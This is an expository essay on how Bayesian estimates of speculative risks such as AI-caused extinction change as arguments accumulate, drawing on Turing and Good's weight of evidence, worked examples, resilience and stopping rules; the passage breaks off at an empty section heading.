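# How estimates of speculative risks change as considerations accumulate, and when experts' credences converge

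## What a speculative risk estimate is, and how one argument changes it

A speculative risk is a possible catastrophe whose probability people have to judge mainly from arguments, because data and tested models are scarce. The standard example is human extinction caused by a technology that does not yet exist. There are no past cases to count, and no model of the process has made successful predictions. By contrast, an insurer can look up the probability of a house fire in a table.

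Other risks lie in between. The 2022 essay *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* compares climate change with the danger that misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) causes human extinction. Climate researchers have models that have been partly validated, evidence about past changes in global temperature, and precise concepts such as "sea level". According to the essay, researchers on misaligned AI at the time had abstract arguments that used ambiguous words like "intelligence", some rough analogies, observations of AI systems that were probably very unlike later ones, and a single precedent in human evolution.

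Estimates of speculative risks can change greatly even when nothing in the outside world has changed. Two careful people may study the same possible catastrophe for years, and each person's estimate may rise and fall by a factor of ten as they encounter new arguments. Their estimates may end up close together or as far apart as when they began. To say when each outcome is likely, we need to describe how a single argument changes an estimate.

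A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and a prior is the credence they held before taking certain considerations into account. A consideration is anything that bears on the claim, whether an argument, an analogy or an observation. A question's stock of considerations is all the considerations that bear on it, including those nobody has found. A full survey is a review that has weighed the whole stock.

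### One update

Bayes' rule gives the change in a credence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the consideration if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a prior of 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. They then learn of a consideration that is three times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 49, which is a credence of 3/52, or about 5.8%.

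Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The log-odds of a 2% credence are ln(1/49), about −3.89. The weight of the consideration is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, here ln 3, or about 1.10. The sum is −2.79, which converts back to 5.8%. A consideration with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 has a weight of −1.10 and would bring the estimate back to 2%. Three more considerations with a likelihood ratio of 3, each independent of the rest, would raise the estimate from 5.8% to 62%, so an estimate can change by a factor of ten without a mistake or a very strong argument.

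The result depends heavily on the prior. A person who starts at 50% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 3 moves to 75%, a rise of 25 percentage points, while the person who started at 2% rises by fewer than 4. Both have moved by 1.10 in log-odds, so they are as far apart on that scale as before. People do seem to start this far apart. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* describes some of those most worried about AI as starting near 50% and asking for evidence that would lower their estimate, while others, including its author, start low and wait for arguments that would raise it. The essay adds that it is unclear what a prior means in such a case.

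The same problem arises in court. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in *Weight of Evidence* that the initial probability of an accused person's guilt is far smaller if we treat him as a random inhabitant of the world than if we know he lives in the village where the crime took place. Good thought it might often be easier to judge the final odds directly. He advised splitting the evidence into pieces, judging the parts as well as the whole, and checking that the judgements are consistent.

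### Where the idea of weight comes from

Alan Turing turned weight of evidence into a practical tool while breaking ciphers in the Second World War. His manuscript, which appeared in typeset form as *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), contains the odds form of Bayes' rule under the name "factor principle". Its example is a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Turing supposed that the man died in bed, that his father died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor, and he made up frequencies that give these facts likelihood ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10. Their product is 64, which raises the odds that the man died of heart failure to 16 to 1. Turing specified that the ratios can be multiplied only if the three facts are independent of one another both among men who die of heart failure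 and among men who do not.

Cipher work could involve thousands of such factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying them. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, recounts in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing called the base-10 unit a ban, after Banbury, where a printer produced the sheets for recording the scores. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence to Johann Lambert in 1760, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce had already written of "weight of evidence" in 1878. After the war, Good developed the concept and argued that doctors, lawyers and juries should use it too.

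One of Turing's examples is closer to a speculative risk, because its prior is a guess. Three messages of a new type all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and the question is whether a rule puts them there. Turing set the prior probability of such a rule at about 1 in 5,000,000, multiplying two guesses by the 1 in 676 chance of that particular pair of letters. If there is no rule, the chance of seeing the pair in all three messages is 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The odds are therefore roughly 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. Turing then called his own argument somewhat fallacious, because he had compared a permanent rule only with pure chance. The pair might be fixed for that day alone or be one of four permitted pairs, and he warned the reader to bear in mind theories that nobody has yet suggested.

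Arguments about speculative risks are very hard to weigh. Judging that a consideration is three times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't requires some picture of all the ways it might not come, and two people with different pictures will give the same argument different weights. The task is somewhat easier because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Good observed that the separate probabilities of a body of legal evidence, given guilt and given innocence, are usually minute and almost impossible to judge, but that their ratio is less difficult to judge.

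John Maynard Keynes had earlier used a similar phrase, "weight of argument", in a different sense. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he proposed that every relevant piece of evidence increases the weight of an argument, whichever way it points. Probability reflects the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while Keynes's weight reflects their sum. If someone learns of one consideration with a likelihood ratio of 3 and another with a ratio of 1/3, the weights of evidence in Turing's and Good's sense cancel and the credence returns to its starting value, but Keynes's weight has increased twice.

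Good had little patience with this quantity, although he showed how to compute a version of it by adding the weights of all the pieces of evidence, ignoring their signs. Keynes himself was unsure how much it mattered. It also may not always grow, because new evidence can reveal one's evidence to be more limited than one had thought, an objection by Jochen Runde that Peden reports in *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*. This must happen often with speculative risks. Someone who believes they have examined every route to a disaster, and then reads about a whole class of routes they had never considered, gains a piece of evidence but also learns that there is more to examine than they supposed.

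### Resilience

Keynes's distinction matters because the same credence can rest on very different foundations. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Estimate Stability*, a forum post, gave three claims that one might hold at 50%:

- a coin known to be fair will land heads
- a friend, Matt, will show up at a party
- someone will invent strong AI by 2080.

Nothing we expect to learn before the toss will change the estimate for the coin, but a telephone call might change the estimate for Matt. A great deal of information could change the estimate for strong AI, but Muehlhauser saw few good ways to improve it other than waiting. He said he knew which model to use for a coin and had some idea how to predict Matt's behaviour, but had no good method for strong AI.

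A credence is more resilient the less one expects further considerations to change it. Muehlhauser suggested simulating the evidence that might arrive and looking at the spread of the resulting estimates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a call to Matt is equally likely to change the estimate to 95% or 5%. The later estimate then has a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, compared with zero for the coin. A reply to the post extends the idea to uncertainty about models. If three equally credible models of AI development give 10%, 50% and 90%, the estimate today is 50%, but the estimate after finding out which model is right has a standard deviation of about 33 points.

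Resilience is always relative to some body of information. The estimate for strong AI may be quite stable over the next week, when little new information will appear, but very unstable under a full survey. Even the coin's 50% changes once we see how the coin landed. Keynes's weight and resilience usually rise together because, as Keynes noted, the more one knows about a phenomenon, the less each further item tends to change one's opinion. But weight can be high while resilience is low, as when a long and thorough inquiry finds that the whole estimate depends on one unanswered question.

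### What may converge, and on what

People who say that estimates of a risk "converge" may mean settling, where one person's estimate stops changing much as they take in further considerations; agreement, where different people's estimates come close to each other; or correctness, where an estimate comes close to the truth.

None of these guarantees another. A person's estimate can settle because they have run out of things to read. Two people's estimates can settle far apart, at 1% and at 40%. A group can agree because all its members learned the same arguments from the same book, and their agreement doesn't make those arguments any better. Keynes stated explicitly that an argument of high weight is not for that reason more likely to be right.

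Sound evidence sometimes misleads even a person who weighs it correctly. Good considered a case in which the evidence has an expected weight of 16 decibans in favour of the truth, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 40, and the possible weights follow a normal distribution. There is still one chance in 740 that the evidence will favour the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. The same distribution implies that the evidence will favour it to some degree about one time in eleven.

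Whether an estimate is correct also depends on what is being estimated. The target can be whether the catastrophe happens, or how high the risk is given everything that could be known beforehand. In a discussion below *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, its author describes the second target as an "objective" probability, roughly the credence one ought to reach with far more complete evidence and arguments. The author gives the example of overpopulation. Someone who first heard in the 1960s or 1970s that serious people feared a collapse might reasonably have given about 10% to the hypothesis that overpopulation was a major risk. With hindsight, the author says, it was not.

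Suppose a person gives 10% to the hypothesis that a technology is truly dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe, and 90% to the hypothesis that it is nearly harmless, with a 0.1% chance. Their credence in the catastrophe is about 5.1%, yet they are sure that with full information the figure would be either 50% or 0.1%. Their estimate is therefore a fair answer to whether the catastrophe will happen, but it poorly describes how high the risk is. If the risk is hard to analyze, they may be unable to rule out either hypothesis, and their estimate can stay in the middle for decades.

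"Everything that could be known" should be limited to what people could learn in advance by investigation and thought, since a being that knew the state of every particle might simply know the outcome. Even with this limit, the target is hard to check. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance of catastrophe and another gives 0.1%, and no catastrophe follows, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is only 0.999/0.7, or about 1.4. If the catastrophe is extinction and it does happen, nobody will be left to record it.

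### Arguments and observations

Bayes' rule was made for observations, such as the result of a coin toss, which nobody can work out beforehand by thinking. A person who hears an argument, however, could in principle have found it by thought alone, from things they already knew.

About one in nine numbers around 8,000 is prime, and among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the share is about 42%. A person who has checked only those three divisors might sensibly hold a credence of 42% that 8,051 is prime. If they then notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, their credence falls to zero, even though they have observed nothing new.

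An ideal Bayesian would not change its estimate on hearing an argument that relied only on what it already knew. The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so it would have drawn every consequence of its evidence at the start. The argument would therefore have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

Real people can still apply the rule if they treat the discovery of an argument as an event. The likelihood ratio is then the chance of encountering an argument that good if the claim is true, divided by the chance of encountering one if it is false. Suppose people can find a plausible argument that a technology will cause catastrophe for 60% of dangerous technologies and 20% of harmless ones. Hearing such an argument then has a likelihood ratio of 3, the figure used in the worked update. The ratio depends on how hard people have searched for arguments and how easily clever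 people can construct plausible ones for false claims, and nobody has good figures for either.

Most considerations about speculative risks combine observations with arguments. Human evolution, for example, is an old observation, but someone had to think of the argument connecting it to AI. Careful thought could in principle exhaust the arguments available from present knowledge. A person who did this would reach the credence that an ideal reasoner with the same prior and observations would have held from the start. New observations may still change that estimate, and thought alone cannot supply them.

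## A model of one person working through a fixed stock of considerations

Suppose that ten considerations bear on whether a certain technology will cause a catastrophe, and that someone studies one of them each month. They begin with a prior and weigh every consideration correctly, and nothing in the outside world changes while they read. Each month they add one weight to their log-odds. After n months,

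final log-odds = prior log-odds + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ is the weight of the first consideration, w₂ the weight of the second, and so on. The equation follows from using Bayes' rule n times. It holds if the considerations are independent of one another, both when the catastrophe is coming and when it isn't.

Peirce came close to this equation in 1878. D'Agostini's *On the Peirce's "balancing reasons rule" failure* (2010) quotes his advice to add up the "feelings of belief" that each argument in favour would produce on its own, then subtract the same total for the arguments against. Peirce held that the remainder is how strongly we ought to believe the claim. He called this "balancing reasons" and remarked that people often do it. His rule has no term for the prior, which amounts to starting everyone at 50%. D'Agostini's *A defense of Columbo* (2010) treats the prior as an initial weight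 of evidence that comes from what we already know, which puts it on the same scale as everything we learn later.

Peirce also noticed a case that his rule gets wrong. Someone draws beans from a large bag, putting each one back, to guess the colour of a hidden bean from the same bag. By D'Agostini's calculation, twenty black beans in a row justify a credence of 95.5% that the hidden bean is black, while 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones justify only 50.4%, although black beans outnumber white ones by 20 in both cases. The draws overlap because they are all evidence about the mix in the bag, so the twentieth black bean adds much less than the first. When considerations overlap, one has to judge the weight of each given those already counted, as in the general formula in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019).

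### Ten considerations in two orders

Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a prior of 2% and study the same ten independent considerations, which have likelihood ratios of 3, 4, 1/2, 5, 1/3, 1/4, 2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2. Anna studies them in that order and Ben in the reverse order.

| Month | Anna's likelihood ratio | Anna's estimate | Ben's likelihood ratio | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.0% | – | 2.0% |
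| 1 | 3 | 5.8% | 2 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 19.7% | 1/3 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 10.9% | 1/2 | 0.68% |
| 4 | 5 | 38.0% | 2 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1/3 | 16.9% | 1/4 | 0.34% |
| 6 | 1/4 | 4.9% | 1/3 | 0.11% |
| 7 | 2 | 9.3% | 5 | 0.56% |
| 8 | 1/2 | 4.9% | 1/2 | 0.28% |
| 9 | 1/3 | 1.7% | 4 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.3% | 3 | 3.3% |

Anna's estimate climbs to 38% in four months and then falls to 3.3%. Ben's falls to 0.11% in six months and then rises to the same 3.3%. Neither has made a mistake. The ten ratios multiply to 5/3 in any order, so starting odds of 1 to 49 always become 5/3 to 49, which is a credence of 3.3%.

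Suppose Anna has so far studied four of the considerations and Ben has studied the other six. Her estimate is then 335 times his, even though they started from the same prior and would weigh every consideration alike. They disagree because they have studied different considerations. If they told each other everything they had learned, both would move to 3.3%.

Other orders produce even wider swings. The five considerations that favour the catastrophe have a combined ratio of 240, and the five that count against it have a combined ratio of 1/144. A reader who met all the favourable ones first would be at 83% halfway through, while one who met all the unfavourable ones first would be at 0.014%. Good suggested that people judging legal evidence remember that the order in which they heard it is "not entirely relevant", and imagine that it had arrived in some other order. The same exercise would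 help here.

A real reader can judge the weights in the table only roughly. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) proposes representing a vague judgement of this kind by a normal curve on the log-odds scale, because independent normal quantities are easy to add. Suppose Anna is unsure of each of her ten weights by about 0.5, a factor of 1.6 in the likelihood ratio, and her errors are independent. She is then unsure of their sum by 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, a factor of nearly 5. Her final 3.3% could reasonably have been anything from 0.7% to 14%. If Ben had judged the ten weights for himself, just as roughly, he and Anna could have reached noticeably different probabilities after reading the same things.

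### Two people with different priors

Clara studies the same ten considerations as Anna and gives them the same weights, but she starts at 20%. Her odds go from 1/4 to 5/12, a credence of 29%, while Anna ends at 3.3%. Clara's odds are 12.25 times Anna's both before and after they read the considerations, a gap of 2.51 in log-odds, but the gap in percentage points grows from 18 to 26. If they read in the same order, the percentage-point gap is even wider in the fourth month, when Clara is at 88% and Anna at 38%.

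Considerations that both people weigh alike can't change the gap between their log-odds, since each person adds the same amount to their own. The gap becomes unimportant only if the whole stock strongly favours one side, because their probabilities then end up close together. If the combined likelihood ratio had been 1 to 1,000 instead of 5/3, Anna's estimate would have fallen from 2% to 0.002% and Clara's from 20% to 0.025%, a difference of about 0.02 percentage points. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the catastrophe, they would have reached 95.3% and 99.6%.

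Whether such a difference is negligible depends on the decision. If Anna and Clara only want to know whether the catastrophe is likely, Anna's 0.002% and Clara's 0.025% give the same answer. If they are deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction, Clara's estimate implies twelve times as much expected harm as Anna's, so she might want to spend much more.

When the combined ratio is as weak as 5/3, the final estimates mostly reflect people's priors. Two experts can therefore put a speculative risk at 3% and 29% even if both have read everything on it and agree about how strong each argument is. Discussing the same arguments further will not bring them closer. They would have to discuss their priors, or find new considerations that favour one side much more strongly.

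### How many considerations a reliable estimate needs

Anna's final estimate is the correct response to ten considerations, but they may still have moved her away from the truth. How often this happens depends on how many considerations there are and how strong they usually are.

Turing solved a version of this problem in 1940 or 1941, while estimating how well a codebreaking method called Banburismus would work. He assumed that the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is normally distributed across cases. According to Good, Turing found that the mean must then be half the variance. Engineers working on radar later needed the same result.

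Good's proof uses the fact that a consideration with weight x is eˣ times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose that the weights of considerations have mean m and standard deviation s when the claim is true. Their probability density is then proportional to

exp(−(x − m)²/2s²)

Dividing the density when the claim is true by eˣ gives the density when it is false. Completing the square shows that the result is also a normal curve, with mean m − s² and standard deviation s, multiplied by the constant exp(s²/2 − m). The total probability must be 1, so the constant must be 1 and m = s²/2. The mean when the claim is false is therefore −s²/2. On average, each consideration moves the log-odds by s²/2 towards the truth.

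If someone weighs considerations correctly and their estimate changes a lot as they read, coherence requires that it also move quickly towards the truth on average. If they give considerations large weights but their estimate gets no closer to the truth in the long run, that is a sign that they have misjudged the weights.

After n independent considerations, the average movement towards the truth is ns²/2. The random part has a standard deviation of s√n, because the variances of independent quantities add. At first the random part is larger, since √n starts out ahead of n when s is small. The two are equal when

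ns²/2 = s√n, that is, when n = 4/s²

If s is 0.69, which corresponds to a typical factor of two in the likelihood ratio, this happens after about 8 considerations. If s is 0.2, a typical factor of about 1.2, it takes 100. The chance that the sum of the weights favours the wrong side falls as follows:

| Considerations weighed | Typical factor of 2 (s = 0.69) | Typical factor of 1.2 (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
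| 1 | 36% | 46% |
| 8 | 16% | 39% |
| 25 | 4% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 16% |

Many considerations are needed because halving the typical weight quadruples the number required. Estimates also wander early on because, with a typical factor of two, a single consideration moves the log-odds towards the truth by only 0.24 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Good called the spread in Turing's distribution disconcertingly large, both for radar and for Banburismus.

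Something similar holds whatever the distribution of the weights, which need not be normal. Good gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, and any other result is four fifths as probable. Suppose the die is fair. On average, one throw in six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and each of the others lowers them by a fifth. The average throw moves the log-odds by only 0.07 towards the truth, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so the expected total movement exceeds its standard deviation after about 24 throws.

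Unlike throws of a die, which can provide evidence indefinitely, the considerations bearing on a speculative risk may run out long before the estimate becomes reliable. Suppose that only twenty considerations bear on some risk and that each has a typical factor of 1.2. Once a person has weighed all twenty, their estimate will stop moving, but there is still about a 33% chance that the considerations as a whole have pushed it the wrong way. Further study of the same considerations would not reduce that chance.

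The further a person's prior is from the truth, the more considerations she needs to correct it. If the catastrophe is coming and Anna starts at 2%, her log-odds must rise by 3.89 before she thinks it more likely than not. This takes about 16 considerations on average, at 0.24 per consideration. Clara, who starts at 20%, needs about six. If no catastrophe is coming, Clara needs about ten more considerations than Anna to reach any given low estimate.

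Anna's ten considerations are an unlikely set by these standards. Their weights have a standard deviation of about 1, which is large. Ten considerations of that size should add up, on average, to 5 in the direction of the truth, which is a likelihood ratio of about 150. Hers add up to 0.51, and the chance of a sum that close to zero is about 4%. This could be bad luck, but a real reader in her position should suspect she had given each consideration too much weight. If she had halved every weight, her estimate would have peaked at 10% instead of 38% and ended at 2.6%.

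### Where the estimate starts

If the stock of considerations about a speculative risk is small or evenly balanced, a person's final estimate depends heavily on their prior, and people have no agreed way of choosing one. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* similarly argues that when a risk is hard to analyse, evidence and arguments can move people only a limited distance from their priors.

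The essay starts with a probability of about 10% that a newly proposed threat to human survival is serious. One reader thought this was too high, because many ideas provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat" and he expected to eventually find about 99% of them implausible. Even if he assigned a 1% risk to each of those and 100% to the remaining case, the average would be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or roughly 2%. Another reader replied that if people take only about ten risks seriously in the first place and one of them is real, the figure is again about 10%. The author then explained that the 10% applied only to the most plausible proposals, and that the starting figure for something like a collapse of the honeybee population would be below 1%.

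Their disagreement was about which other cases to count. The starting probability is very low if AI belongs with every alarming idea anyone has ever had, but much higher if it belongs on a short list with nuclear war and pandemics. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which list to use.

The log-odds scale shows how strong the arguments must be to raise a low starting credence. Suppose someone gives 0.1% to the claim that an accident with a particular technology will directly cause human extinction, because the claim names one technology among many and people generally try not to die out. To reach 10%, they need a combined likelihood ratio of 111, which is a shift of about +2 in base-10 log-odds. Reaching 50% takes about +3, and 90% takes about +4. Two people who both started at 0.1% and are now at 10% and 90% therefore agree that the arguments strongly favour the claim, and disagree only about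 how strongly. An example of something going wrong with the technology does little to settle their disagreement, since the person at 10% has already accepted much evidence of that sort.

If the catastrophe really is coming and considerations typically change its odds by a factor of two, up or down, a person who starts at 0.1% would need about 20 considerations on average to reach 10%, and about 38 to reach 90%. Few people could list 38 independent arguments about any speculative risk. Anyone who has gone from 0.1% to 90% must therefore think that at least a few of the arguments are very strong, and should be able to say which.

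In the same discussion, a reader made an argument of that kind. The reader wrote that a plausible case for AI systems more powerful than humans within a century was enough by itself to make the risk fairly high, and that 50% might not be an unreasonable starting point for extinction given such a powerful technology. The 0.1% estimate applies to any named technology before one knows how powerful it will be, while the 50% estimate already assumes that the technology will surpass humans. To move from 0.1% to 50%, a person has to treat that single fact as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Stating the ratio makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. It also makes double counting easier to spot, because a person who starts at 50% on account of the technology's power can't use that power again to raise the estimate.

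The philosopher David Thorstad defends much lower starting points in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future should be a priority now, rely on claims such as that AI and biological threats pose a significant existential risk in the near term, and that humanity is living through a "time of perils" after which the risk will drop. Thorstad argues that these claims are implausible before one looks at the evidence, so they deserve low priors, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to move us far from those priors.

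Thorstad's general reason for the low priors is that people can make countless strong claims about the distant future, and most of these exclude one another, so most must have very low probabilities. His comic example is a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would readily give this a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The versions of the time of perils that lead to the largest estimates of value combine the claims that existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of even 1 in 100,000.

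Thorstad is partly criticizing an argument by the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad objects that Yetter-Chappell gives the 1% without any substantial new argument for the claim itself. Yetter-Chappell replied below the post that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for readers who roughly shared his priors. He also said he did not find the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. A third participant thought the real dispute was whether the time of perils deserves a very low credence, and was inclined to side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000.

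Thorstad's argument about competing claims is strongest against detailed claims. If a story has four parts and each has a probability of 1 in 10 given the parts before it, the whole story has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The argument is much weaker against a broad claim such as "this technology will cause human extinction", which covers every way that could happen and so may not be very improbable even if each detailed version is.

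His point about insufficient evidence also has to apply to the whole stock of considerations, since weak arguments can add up. If a claim is true, a hundred independent considerations with a typical factor of 1.2 give an average sum of 2 in its favour, which is a likelihood ratio of about 7. That would take a reader who started at 2% to 13%. A reader who started at one in a million would reach seven in a million and could fairly say that the whole literature had made no practical difference. Both would have responded correctly to the literature, so their dispute has to be about the reasons for starting at 2% or at one in a million.

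### When to stop

Reading takes time, so a person eventually has to act on the estimate they have. Keynes wondered how much information one should gather first, and found no clear principle for deciding. When the philosopher T. Seidenfeld raised this question in the discussion of Good's survey, Good replied that the returns from new evidence diminish once one has enough of it, and that how much is enough depends on the initial probability and on what is at stake. A judge who thinks the odds of guilt or innocence have reached a million to one will end the case, because the expected benefit of more evidence is no longer worth the time.

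The judge in this example stops when nearly certain, but a person assessing a speculative risk may never become nearly certain. Lewis (2023), in *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, argues that people should decide when their estimate is resilient enough, whatever its level. Someone who insists on being 90% sure before acting, but who stays at 60% however much they think, will deliberate forever.

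Lewis illustrates the rule with a person who is 60% confident that they should go to medical school and expects a year's further thought to move that figure by about 20 percentage points. They have roughly a 30% chance of ending the year thinking medical school is the wrong choice, so the delay may be worthwhile. Suppose that after the year they are at 58% and expect another year to move them by only 5 points. They still think there is a 42% chance that going is a mistake, but there is only a 6% chance that another year would change their mind, so they should go.

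Good's judge also fits this rule, because a person who is nearly certain can't expect to change their mind much. Lewis points out that someone who is 99% sure of rain on Friday can't also think there is a 20% chance that they will be only 60% sure in an hour. Even if they expected to be completely sure in every other case, their expected confidence in an hour would be 92%, which is below the 99% they have now.

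Further reading about a risk is useful if it could change the decision. Suppose a government will pay for a precaution if the risk is above 1%, and Anna has advised it that the risk is 3.3%. She then hears that there may be an eleventh consideration, with a typical factor of two. It has about an 8% chance of bringing her estimate below 1%. If the consideration would take years to study and the precaution is cheap, the government should not wait. Studying the consideration would be much more useful if the threshold were 3%. Anna could help by reporting the resilience of her estimate along with the estimate, as Lewis recommends in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023). One of his examples is a best guess of 0.37 that the speaker expects an hour's thought to raise or lower by a factor of two.

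Lewis thinks that people can get a fair idea of how much their estimate will change from how much it has moved so far. If the swings are getting smaller, they can judge how much further study would add. The hardest case is someone whose estimate is 70% one morning, 40% that evening and 55% the next week, with no sign of settling. Lewis advises such a person to decide once it is clear that the swings have stopped shrinking. Their estimate will probably change again, but they have no reason to expect the later one to be better.

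In the discussion of *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, he adds that an estimate may keep swinging because strong evidence is moving a weak prior, or because the person is over-updating, which means changing their estimate too much in response to each new item. Turing's result can help distinguish the two. If someone has correctly weighed 50 independent considerations with a typical factor of two, their sum should be about 12 in the direction of the truth, and the chance that it lies within 1 of zero is less than 1%. A person who still swings by factors of two after 50 considerations and is back where they started has almost certainly been over-updating or counting the same consideration many times.

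Other readers saw problems with the rule. One described a person who is close to choosing a career and then discovers a whole field of new options and arguments, so that an estimate that had seemed resilient no longer holds. The person could not have predicted this from how much their estimate had swung in the past. Another noted that people easily find out when they have deliberated too long, because the extra effort changes nothing, but seldom find out when they stopped too soon. He recommended erring on the side of thinking longer.

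Lewis also observes that trying an option often teaches more than further thought, but that this does not work for choices that are very hard to reverse. Nobody can try out a technology that might cause human extinction and then reconsider. His rule needs a further restriction when a choice could harm other people. One person's resilient confidence may not be enough to justify such a choice, especially if they have not compared their judgement with anyone else's.

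## Which way an estimate should be expected to move

Anna's estimate rose from 2% to 38%, then fell to 3.3%. At the start, she could not have expected it to rise on average. If she had expected her reading to move her from 2% to 4% on average, she would already have had reason to be at 4%.

The proof takes two lines. Let H be the claim and E something the person may learn:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

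P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The right-hand side of the second line averages the person's two possible future credences, weighting each by the chance that they will come to hold it. The same steps work for any number of possible outcomes. A coherent person's credences therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, illustrates the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and also if she stayed, since they said the devil had detained her. But if flight makes guilt more probable, staying must make it less probable.

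The rule also applies to finding new arguments. Suppose, as before, that a search turns up a plausible argument for catastrophe for 60% of dangerous technologies and 20% of harmless ones. Someone who starts at 2% has a 20.8% chance of finding such an argument, which would raise their estimate to 5.8%, and a 79.2% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 1.0%. The estimate will probably fall, but its expected value is still 2%.

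This is consistent with Turing's result that considerations move an estimate towards the truth on average, because a person doesn't know which way the truth lies. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, someone starts at 50%. Their expected credence after seeing the evidence is 60% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false. They think the two equally likely, so the average is still 50%.

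The proof assumes that the person changes their credence only by learning things and weighing them correctly. Some philosophers have defended a stronger principle, which Bas van Fraassen named Reflection. It requires people to treat their future selves as experts, however their credences come to change. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) denies that rationality requires this. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses. Ulysses foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement, so he had no reason to adopt in advance whatever he would believe while listening to it.

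### Why the direction is often predictable

The martingale property requires the average of the possible future credences to equal the present one, but their distribution can be lopsided. People sometimes infer from the property that a rational estimate should be as likely to rise as to fall, and so that a forecast that goes from 60% to 63%, then 69%, then 72% shows that the forecaster is too slow. Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that this inference is a mistake.

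His example is a forecaster who in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. The forecaster thinks Macron will probably win, so they should also think the next piece of news will probably favour him. If it does, they might go up to 63%, and if it doesn't, down to 54%. The fall is twice as large as the rise, so the rise must be twice as likely for the average to stay at 60%. The forecaster can therefore be two-thirds sure that their estimate is about to go up and still have no reason to raise it now.

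Good news for Macron is informative even though the forecaster expected it, because they were not certain it would come. The figures in the example imply that such news would appear 70% of the time if he were going to win and about 62% of the time if he were going to lose. A run of mildly good news therefore raises the forecast steadily, which in hindsight looks as if the forecaster updated too slowly.

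Lewis explains the general pattern by imagining that a forecaster whose estimate is 60% becomes omniscient. Their estimate would have a 60% chance of moving to 100% and a 40% chance of moving to 0%. Learning a little more moves them part of the way, so smaller changes also tend to be upward. This tendency to move toward the nearer extreme gets stronger as the estimate approaches 0 or 100%. It disappears at 50%, where a symmetrical random walk can be a fair description.

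A deadline produces an even more regular drift. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening each day. The first estimate of the chance that it happens within 100 days should be 9.52%. If it doesn't happen on the first day, the estimate should fall to 9.43%, and after 50 days without the event it should be 4.9%. Each day, forecasters can be 99.9% sure that tomorrow's estimate will be slightly lower. They still shouldn't adopt the lower figure today, because there is a 0.1% chance that tomorrow's estimate will be 100%.

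When someone thinks a speculative risk is unlikely, the usual prediction is that further study will lower their estimate. If it instead rises month after month, they can't tell from that alone whether they have been too slow to update or have met unexpected evidence. Lewis recommends checking calibration over many questions, for example whether events a forecaster gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. If the forecaster updates too slowly, their later forecasts on each question will tend to be less confident than the results justify. Nobody has a long record of resolved extinction risks to check this way.

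People also can't show that they judged a risk well by pointing out that others later moved towards their view. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is a well-calibrated 90%, and a forecaster who says 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the consensus moves towards the forecaster as the evidence comes in, so the forecaster appears to have anticipated the consensus. But the forecaster's Brier score, which measures squared error, is 0.196, worse than the consensus score of 0.180.

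### How much more worried a person can expect to become

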